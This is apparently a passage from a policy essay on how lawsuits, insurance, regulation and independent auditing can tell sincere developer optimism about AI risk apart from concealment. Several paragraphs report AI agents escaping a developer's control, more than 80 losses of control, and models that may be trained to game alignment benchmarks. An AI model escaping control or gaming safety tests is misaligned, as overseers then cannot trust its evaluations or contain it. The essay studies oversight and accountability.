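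The warnings are less secret than the word "suppressed" implies. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before a Google release, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time to test it. If this is true, a warning reached the top of the company, which press reports of hurried testing had not established. But the request for more time doesn't show that staff had found a danger. Florida also wrote its complaint before any discovery, so it took most of its inside information from journalists, especially from a *New Yorker* article published in April.

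Florida also cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which the company acknowledged that the model might give advice on committing crimes. The report is good evidence that OpenAI knew about the problem but, because it was public, poor evidence that the company hid it. Florida's better argument is that the parents who saw the advertisements had not read the report.

Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, took this approach much further on November 12, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law that Bonta used. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies heavily on public statements by the companies and their leaders. The plaintiffs quote Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go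 very badly, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They also praise the defendants for being frank.

On this theory, the companies believe the danger is high, have said so publicly, and act wrongly by continuing anyway. The plaintiffs can prove what the defendants believe without an internal email, but they must also convince a court that building something one has called dangerous is an unfair business practice, which is much harder. Most of the quotations are also about AI in general rather than any company's current model.

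The suit might make developers less candid. Chief executives who read it will see that their public estimates of danger can become evidence against their companies, and that plaintiffs would have less to quote from a company that gave no estimate. If the case succeeds, lawyers will probably advise executives to stop giving such figures.

### What has come out so far

The richest collection of internal material about an AI developer comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. Musk sued over the company's move away from being a nonprofit, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. The evidence included the private diary of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In 2017 he wrote that the founders could not say they were "committed to the non-profit", and that saying so would have been a lie if they changed the structure three months later.

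Brockman's diary can be read in two ways, even though a diary is about as close as a court can get to a record of someone's belief. He may have been planning to mislead Musk, or taking care not to say something false. The diary also concerns OpenAI's structure and money, not the dangers of its models.

Other evidence is closer to safety. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to the board that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying". The memo, which relied heavily on material from another executive, Mira Murati, came up when Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath. Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified that the board had little confidence that it was getting honest information. Altman told the jury that he was an honest and trustworthy businessman. Florida repeats a *New Yorker* account that in 2023 Altman told a colleague that OpenAI's lawyers had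 excused a new model from safety review. When asked, the general counsel wrote that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

In the earlier example, the engineers' warning never reached the executives. Here, the chief executive allegedly gave the directors a more favorable account of safety procedures than the facts supported. If so, some of the people responsible for OpenAI's public statements could have been sincere because he had misled them. But nothing Florida quotes from this material shows that anyone at OpenAI privately rated the risk of a catastrophe higher than the company's published assessment did.

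Reuters reported in January 2026 that documents from New Mexico's suit against Meta showed child safety staff objecting to AI companions that could hold romantic conversations with minors. Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively. Staff can describe this kind of hazard clearly in an email because they know roughly what the product will do, but people rarely write emails about whether the chance of a disaster is 0.2% or 2%.

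Plaintiffs can also use evidence from one case in another. Florida's complaint draws on the depositions and testimony in Musk's suit. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), in which a ChatGPT user sues over harm he blames on the product, quotes Murati's accusation that Altman told different people opposite things. Even a complete win in the Musk case would not have let OpenAI withdraw that testimony.

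### What discovery misses

Discovery starts only after harm or suspicion. The tobacco papers came out after decades of deaths. With AI, a smaller failure can raise suspicion sooner, and California subpoenaed OpenAI about ten weeks after the company announced the Hugging Face attack. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, the US Federal Trade Commission was reportedly stepping up its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers around the same time. But a developer whose models have caused no visible trouble may never be subpoenaed, even if it has badly misjudged them.

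Lawyers can also find only what somebody recorded, and companies learn to write less down after seeing other companies embarrassed by their records. DuPont ran workshops on what not to write. Google, itself a leading AI developer, let many internal chats delete automatically and taught employees to copy lawyers on sensitive messages. In 2024 the judge in the US government's case against its search business wrote that he was taken aback by how far it went to avoid leaving a paper trail. He ruled against Google anyway, because the government could prove a monopoly from contracts and market shares. A plaintiff trying to prove what an AI developer believed about a rare event would have no such substitute for internal records.

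A company can hide even written work by sending it through lawyers. The law protects confidential requests for legal advice, and often protects material that lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. It doesn't protect the underlying facts. If a safety team tests a model in the ordinary course of its work, the company can't make the result secret by copying a lawyer on the email. If a lawyer commissions the test to prepare for a lawsuit, the company has a much better chance of withholding the report. Minnesota obtained its 39,000 documents only because the judge found that the tobacco companies had probably used their lawyers to further a fraud. To make that argument, a plaintiff must already have some evidence of deception.

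Hindsight can make an old warning look like stronger evidence of concealment than it is. In a company where people worry about many things, someone will often have predicted whatever goes wrong. Suppose that after a failure, lawyers would find an earlier written warning at 60% of sincere developers and 90% of those that were concealing the risk. The warning is then only 1.5 times as likely under concealment. An investigator who initially put the probability of concealment at 20% would raise it to about 27%, though a jury shown the memo might raise it much further. Knowing how many similar warnings the company received, and how many were false alarms, would help in judging the memo. A developer that encourages its engineers to write down their doubts will also look worse in court than one that doesn't.

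Discovery may also show that the developer meant what it said. If OpenAI's records showed that nobody there noticed the signs before Hugging Face called, that would defeat the allegation of knowing deception and, in an ordinary fraud case, would probably end the case. But people who had relied on the company's assurances would have been just as wrong about its tests as if it had lied.

### What outsiders gain from exposure

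Even records that clear a company of deliberate concealment can reveal facts that outsiders need. If nobody at OpenAI noticed the signs, a leading developer failed for weeks to see that its own agents had escaped, and anyone judging the safety of its next model should take that into account. Emails help to show what somebody believed, but test results and incident logs are often more useful for judging safety because independent experts can use them to form their own view of the risk.

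California's case has already produced one such fact. By the state's account, OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control, and the public knows this even though no judge has yet ruled on whether the company misled anyone. The figure is crude because it may combine trivial episodes with serious ones, but it is still a better starting point than 27.

Secrecy orders will partly determine how much more becomes public. Companies usually persuade courts to keep sensitive discovery material confidential, and many cases settle before a trial makes it public. Researchers can read the tobacco papers because Minnesota insisted on public access in the settlement. An AI developer would have a stronger case for secrecy than the cigarette makers had, since a detailed log of a successful attack could teach others to repeat it. A judge could let independent experts read the logs under a duty of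 confidence, but everyone else would have to trust the experts.

The prospect of exposure may also change what developers do. OpenAI now has to explain why it gave the state and the public different numbers of incidents. Another developer could avoid that by publishing the larger number at the start, or by not keeping a careful count.

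## Designing liability and regulation for each failure

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a $5 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution prevents $10 million of harm on average, so it is worth taking. A developer that believes the 2% figure and expects to pay for any harm will take it, because it cuts the developer's expected liability by $10 million.

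Now suppose the developer can hide its role in the harm and expects to pay only 30% of the time. It then expects the precaution to save it only $3 million, so it skips the precaution. The standard economic remedy, which Polinsky and Shavell set out in a 1998 article on punitive damages, is for the court to award the harm divided by the chance that the developer has to pay. Here the award would be $1 billion / 0.3, or about $3.3 billion, and the precaution would again be worth $10 million to the developer.

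Multiplying damages by 3.3 does not give a sincere optimist that puts the risk at 0.2% enough reason to take the precaution. Even if this developer is certain to pay for any harm, it expects the precaution to save it $1 million. The multiplier raises that to $3.3 million, which is still less than the precaution costs.

Let M be the multiplier, q the chance that the developer has to pay, and b the probability of harm that it believes. It takes the precaution if

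M × q × (b / 2) × $1 billion > $5 million.

Setting M to 1/q cancels q but leaves b unchanged. The table shows how much each developer expects to save by taking the precaution.

| The developer | Ordinary damages | Damages × 3.3 | Damages × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 2%, certain to pay | $10 million | $33 million | $100 million |
| Believes 2%, pays 30% of the time | $3 million | $10 million | $30 million |
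| Believes 0.2%, certain to pay | $1 million | $3.3 million | $10 million |

Tenfold damages would persuade the optimist to take precautions, but they would badly distort the choices of a developer that estimates risk accurately. That developer would spend up to $100 million on a precaution that prevents $10 million of harm. If another $10 million of expected harm remained after the precaution, the developer would expect to pay $100 million in damages and might shelve a model worth $50 million to its users.

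Reserving tenfold damages for optimists, the developers that honestly underestimate a risk, wouldn't make them more careful, because they don't know they are underestimating it and would expect a court to charge them the ordinary rate. A multiplier can correct concealment, because a concealer knows what it is hiding. Most US states roughly follow this distinction, allowing punitive damages only for something like malice, fraud or conscious disregard of a danger.

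Larger damages may still change b indirectly, by giving a developer more reason to check its estimate of the risk. Suppose the optimist is 95% sure that the risk is 0.1% but thinks there is a 5% chance that it is 2.1%, which averages to 0.2%. Under ordinary damages, it would pay up to $275,000 for a test that showed which figure was correct. With damages multiplied by 3.3, it would pay up to $1.5 million. But a developer that was certain of its estimate would pay nothing in either case.

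### Using someone else's estimate

Defenders of liability can reply that a court can judge the risk for itself rather than rely only on the developer's belief. In a negligence case, the court compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented. Learned Hand, who wrote the opinion in the 1932 tugboat case, later expressed this comparison as a formula. A $5 million precaution that prevents $10 million of expected harm is well worth its cost, so a developer that skipped it was negligent, even if it sincerely believed the risk was 0.2%.

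A negligence rule also gives a developer more to gain from taking care. Under strict liability, the precaution halves the developer's expected bill, so it takes the precaution only if it believes the risk is above 1%. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing, so it takes the precaution if it believes the risk is above 0.5%. The mixed developer from the first table, which believed the risk was 0.8%, would take the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability, while the sincere optimist would skip it under both.

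This assumes that the developer knows a court would expect the precaution. An optimistic developer thinks that spending $5 million would prevent only $1 million of harm, and it may well expect a judge to agree. An outside standard is therefore more useful if it is written down in advance. Kierans and colleagues argue that because American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, they could give legal weight to voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST. But the standard has to name the precaution, because an optimistic developer can easily believe that it already complies with a general instruction to manage its risks.

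Insurers can also replace the developer's estimate with their own. Ignoring overheads and profit, an insurer that believes the risk is 2% would charge about $20 million to cover the $1 billion, or $10 million if the developer takes the precaution. An optimistic developer would think both prices absurd. It would still have a reason to take the precaution, because spending $5 million on it would save a certain $10 million in premiums.

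An optimistic developer would not buy this policy voluntarily, though, because it thinks the cover is worth only $2 million. The law or the developer's customers would have to require it. The developer would then look for the insurer with the lowest estimate, so the same selection effect that can make published risks too low would also make premiums too low. If one insurer estimated the risk at 0.8%, it would offer a discount of only $4 million, and the developer would again skip the precaution.

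Concealment causes a different problem, because insurers rely heavily on what applicants tell them. An insurer can often cancel a policy if the applicant misstated something important. This gives a developer a reason to be truthful, but if it lies anyway, there may be no insurance to compensate its victims.

Insurance should work best for harms that happen fairly often, such as data leaks and break-ins, because insurers can compare their prices with claims. It is much less useful for a catastrophe that has never happened, where an insurer may know less about the risk than the developer does.

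### Losses nobody can pay

All of these calculations assume that the developer can pay the damages. If a company worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of harm, it pays for at most a tenth of it, and no multiplier can recover the rest. The company therefore has too little reason to take care, even if it estimates the risk correctly and cannot hide anything. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no court to award damages, and insurers might be unable to pay, as Anthropic warned in its S-1.

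Nuclear power is the usual precedent. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American liability for a nuclear accident at the most insurance the industry can get. Victims can expect quick payment up to the cap, but an accident could do more damage than the cap covers. Kierans and colleagues suggest rewarding AI developers that adopt certified safety practices with a similar cap. This would appeal most to a developer that fears a huge bill. A developer that is sincerely optimistic about risk expects no such bill, so it would do little to earn the cap.

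Another part of the nuclear system may work better for developers who honestly underestimate risk. After a serious accident at one reactor, the operators of all the others have to contribute to the compensation, so each has a financial reason to care about safety at the other reactors. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer's rivals would have a reason to challenge a risk estimate they thought was too low, and they are among the few outsiders with the expertise to do it.

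The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts could make developers pay for uninsurable risks when smaller accidents reveal them. Suppose a careless practice causes a $1 million break-in, and the same practice carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster. The court could add $10 million to the damages. An optimistic developer would then pay for the larger risk even if it didn't believe the risk was real, and early enough to change its practices. But a jury would have to estimate the 1 in 10,000 figure, a probability that experts can't measure.

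Shavell argued in 1984 that safety regulation has the advantage over liability when companies can't pay for the harm or are likely to escape a lawsuit, and that liability has the advantage when companies know more about the risks than the regulator does. AI developers do know more, but the argument for leaving the decision to the better-informed party depends on that party using its information well. A sincerely overoptimistic developer estimates the risk less accurately than the regulator despite having better information.

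### Correcting a forecast without judging the forecaster

In *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg (2005) argues that simple reality checks can reduce sincere optimism in forecasts, while deliberate misrepresentation calls for accountability. His best-known reality check is reference class forecasting. The forecaster finds a group of similar past projects, works out how their results compared with their forecasts, and adjusts the new forecast accordingly.

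The UK has used a version of this since 2003, when the Treasury told officials to add a percentage to the estimated cost of public projects to allow for optimism. The starting figure was 24% for ordinary buildings and 200% for projects to develop new equipment, and officials could reduce it if they showed they had dealt with particular risks. For railways, the transport department adopted figures that Flyvbjerg helped to calculate from past projects. A rail planner with a £1 billion estimate would budget £1.4 billion for an even chance of staying within budget, or £1.57 billion for an 80% chance. Officials can make these adjustments without deciding whether the planner is deluded or lying.

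A uniform adjustment corrects forecasts on average but not individually. The overruns on Flyvbjerg's rail projects had a standard deviation of 38.4 percentage points, so the same percentage would be far too much for some projects and far too little for others. The adjustment also works better on planners who believe their own quotes than on those who lie, because a liar who knows that officials will add 40% can quote 29% less and end up with the original figure.

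Reference classes can help estimate the risk of rare disasters too. In his appendix to the Challenger report, Feynman described a safety officer's study of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA's managers had put it at 1 in 100,000. The shuttle program ended in 2011 with two shuttles lost in 135 flights, about 1 in 68, so an estimate based only on the record of earlier rockets could have been far more accurate than the managers' estimate.

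AI has no such record. Hardly any models as capable as the latest ones have existed long enough to show how often such models cause a catastrophe. The records of older software or other dangerous technologies could be used instead, but a developer and its critics would choose different ones and get very different estimates of the risk.

A regulator could still build a reference class for the smaller claims that support a risk estimate, such as that a test environment was sealed or that a filter was running. Developers have withdrawn several such claims. Suppose one in ten such claims is false and a risk report depends on three of them. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only 73%. Counting these errors would stop a developer from treating its safeguards as certain, though the count would miss errors nobody has found and wouldn't show how often a broken safeguard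 leads to disaster.

### Tests, margins and approval

A regulator can also require a precaution whether or not the developer thinks it is necessary. In the example, such a rule would make both the optimist and the concealer spend the $5 million. It would also make a developer whose real risk is 0.2% spend $5 million to prevent $1 million of harm.

**Required tests** are the most direct answer to deliberate ignorance, because a developer can no longer avoid a bad result by not looking. But the regulator has to choose the right tests. Cotra says it is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment benchmarks show that models are safe, or only that training taught them to game the benchmarks. Developers would be tempted to train their models to game any test on a published list, and passing an outdated test might make everyone more confident than they should be. A regulator could change the tests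 without notice, but developers could fairly complain that they did not know what they had to pass.

**Fixed safety margins** are common in engineering. Engineers choose elevator cables that can hold several times the expected load, however confident they are in the estimate. A regulator could similarly require an AI developer to act as though it had crossed a danger threshold once it came within a set distance of it. If such a rule had applied to Anthropic once its research speedup reached 1.5, instead of 2, it would have mattered much less whether "not yet by a factor of 2" candidly described an estimate just below 2. A developer concealing its estimate would also have to tell a bigger lie, because it would have to report 1.97 as less than 1.5.

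The hard part is deciding how wide the margin should be. Brinsa reports that most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had before, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. A margin wide enough to cover that whole range would treat a company with a 1.3-times speedup like one with a 3-times speedup, and might slow down harmless work.

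**Approval before release** gives the decision to someone who does not profit from the model, but it can delay release. If each week of review costs the developer and its users $10 million, a review of more than two weeks would cost more than it could save in the example, where the expected harm is $20 million. If the possible harm were $100 billion, the expected harm would be $2 billion, and a six-month review would be worth its $260 million cost if it reduced the risk by more than about an eighth. Approval therefore makes most sense for very large harms that developers can't pay for.

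Regulators make mistakes too. The public usually blames them for disasters they allowed and seldom notices the useful products they delayed, which encourages caution. But regulators can also come to see an industry the way its managers do, and they depend on it for information. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived American regulators about software on the 737 MAX, an airliner model involved in two crashes that killed 346 people. Approval doesn't remove the need to punish lying, because an agency given false information can approve something dangerous in good faith.

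### A trial of honest auditing

Someone also has to check what developers report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on how to organize this. It reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the more polluting factories had been required since 1996 to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict, since the state could ban an inaccurate auditor and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

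Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it usually cost to do one properly, which suggests that auditors skipped some measurements. When independent technicians took readings at factories under the old system, they found that 29% of audit readings had falsely reported pollution within the legal limit. For particulates, a harmful type of air pollution, auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit when the real figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

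The experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly chose about half to keep the old system, and changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work.
- They sent technicians to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, they tied the auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the technicians'.

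Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the factories with the new rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. Average emissions at the factories under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest factories, which faced the state's harshest penalties.

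The old audits look more like fabrication than unconscious bias, since many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a perfect score. Bazerman's experiment suggests that auditors can also favor a client without meaning to. The researchers in Gujarat did not have to distinguish fabrication from bias, because an auditor with no client to please has less reason to lie or to deceive itself.

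Duflo and colleagues made all four changes at once, so they can't say how much each contributed, and they warn that the results may not carry over to other industries. AI differs most in what a second team can check. Technicians can measure smoke from the same chimney twice, and a second team could rerun a developer's test of how well a model hacks computers or check whether a filter is on, but no instrument measures the chance that humans lose control of a model.

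Where a regulator can repeat a developer's tests, repeating even a few can make lying risky. Suppose a developer reports 50 test results and falsifies five of them. A regulator that reruns ten at random has a 69% chance of picking at least one false result. If the developer falsified only one, the chance is 20%, so a developer with one terrible result to hide might still risk it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's report

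METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how much a careful reader can find with limited access. Jurkovic and colleagues, who call the review "relatively lightweight", agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable of that much damage, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards had persuaded them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

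The rating may therefore be right but unreliable, because the same methods could also produce a low rating for a more capable model whose risk is much higher. An outside reader can catch this kind of error even if everyone at the company is sincere, because the reader only has to judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence.

The review was less suited to catching concealment. Anthropic wrote the only document METR relied on, and a company hiding something could have left it out of the internal version too. Comparing the two versions was still useful, because the internal report contained examples missing from the public one that made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

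Reviews can also improve a disclosure after publication. When METR reviewed the February report, it published an original and an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public version as they had discussed. A sincere company has reason to welcome the chance to correct its report, and although a company concealing a risk might make the same changes, its new claims would give investigators more to check.

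### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a more ambitious arrangement in October that gives a METR team access similar to an employee's. Sizov's *Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood* (2026) reports that the six team members have company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

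In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal if OpenAI released the model in the meantime. Limited scopes could also leave a danger unexamined if each assessor assumed that another was covering it.

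Of all these measures, embedded evaluators have the best chance of catching concealment, because they can see test results and hear what staff think before the company decides what to publish. They can also notice that an obvious test is missing, but they may not be able to get anyone to run it. In METR's study of Anthropic's research speedup, Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

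Outsiders learn less from this than the evaluators do. In that study, METR could report that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, and METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", according to Brinsa. Those terms allowed much broader redactions than the narrow categories announced in October, so the next assessment will be a better test of the new promise.

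*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given. Gyges adds that an accountant with similar personal ties would have to step aside. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. Anthropic published its terms a month after Gyges wrote. Giving up the veto answers part of the complaint, but Anthropic still chose its assessor and need not choose it again.

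Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess and should not depend on it. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but evaluators who share an office and many assumptions with the company's staff can still sincerely make the same mistakes. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that such examiners had been too deferential to the banks, despite having legal powers that METR lacks. Embedded evaluators may therefore be better at exposing a secret than at challenging optimism they have come to share. A second team that had never worked in the company's offices could help challenge that optimism.

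### Audits under Illinois law

The annual audits that start in Illinois in 2028 would probably catch some unintended failures, such as a filter that has been off for months. They should also reveal when a company has not run a test it promised. But a developer can follow a weak framework perfectly, so the audits would do little about a risk estimate that is too low because the framework requires too little evidence.

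The audits will have the same problem Gujarat's audits originally had if developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies usually do for their accounts. The state could instead collect a fee from every large developer, assign the auditors itself and pay a second team to repeat a sample of the checks. A shortage of qualified people could make this difficult. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and choosing auditors at random from a very short list would do little to make them independent of their clients.

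### When the regulator cannot tell

A regulator that sees a suspiciously low estimate has to consider that the developer may be mistaken, lying or right. Suppose ten developers each report a risk of 0.2% and skip the $5 million precaution. The true risk is 2% for seven of them. Five of those seven are sincere optimists, and two are concealers that expect to pay 30% of the time. The other three developers have reported their risk correctly.

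If the regulator multiplies damages for concealment by 3.3, only the two concealers change their behavior. They spend $10 million and prevent $20 million of harm, for a net gain of $10 million. If the regulator instead requires all ten developers to take the precaution, they spend $50 million and prevent $73 million of harm, for a net gain of $23 million.

Suppose that seven of the ten were right, two were optimists and one was a concealer. Requiring the precaution would cost $50 million and prevent only $37 million of harm, a net loss of $13 million, while the multiplier would still gain $5 million. To choose between the policies, the regulator needs to know how often a low estimate is correct at least as much as it needs to know who is lying. Independent tests can help it estimate that frequency even when they reveal nothing about motives.

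The size of the harm can change the answer. Suppose the harm in the second group were $10 billion and no developer could pay more than $1 billion. The concealer still expects the precaution to save it only $3 million, and the multiplier no longer works because the developer has no more money to take. The requirement still costs $50 million, but it now prevents $370 million of harm. For harms this large, a regulator can reasonably require precautions from every developer, even though most probably don't need them.

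Regulation based on required tests and approvals would still need penalties for lying, because it depends on developers reporting their results truthfully. But it should reserve the heaviest penalties for proven concealment. If it punishes an honest mistake as severely as a lie, a sincerely optimistic developer that discovers its own mistake has a strong reason to conceal it.
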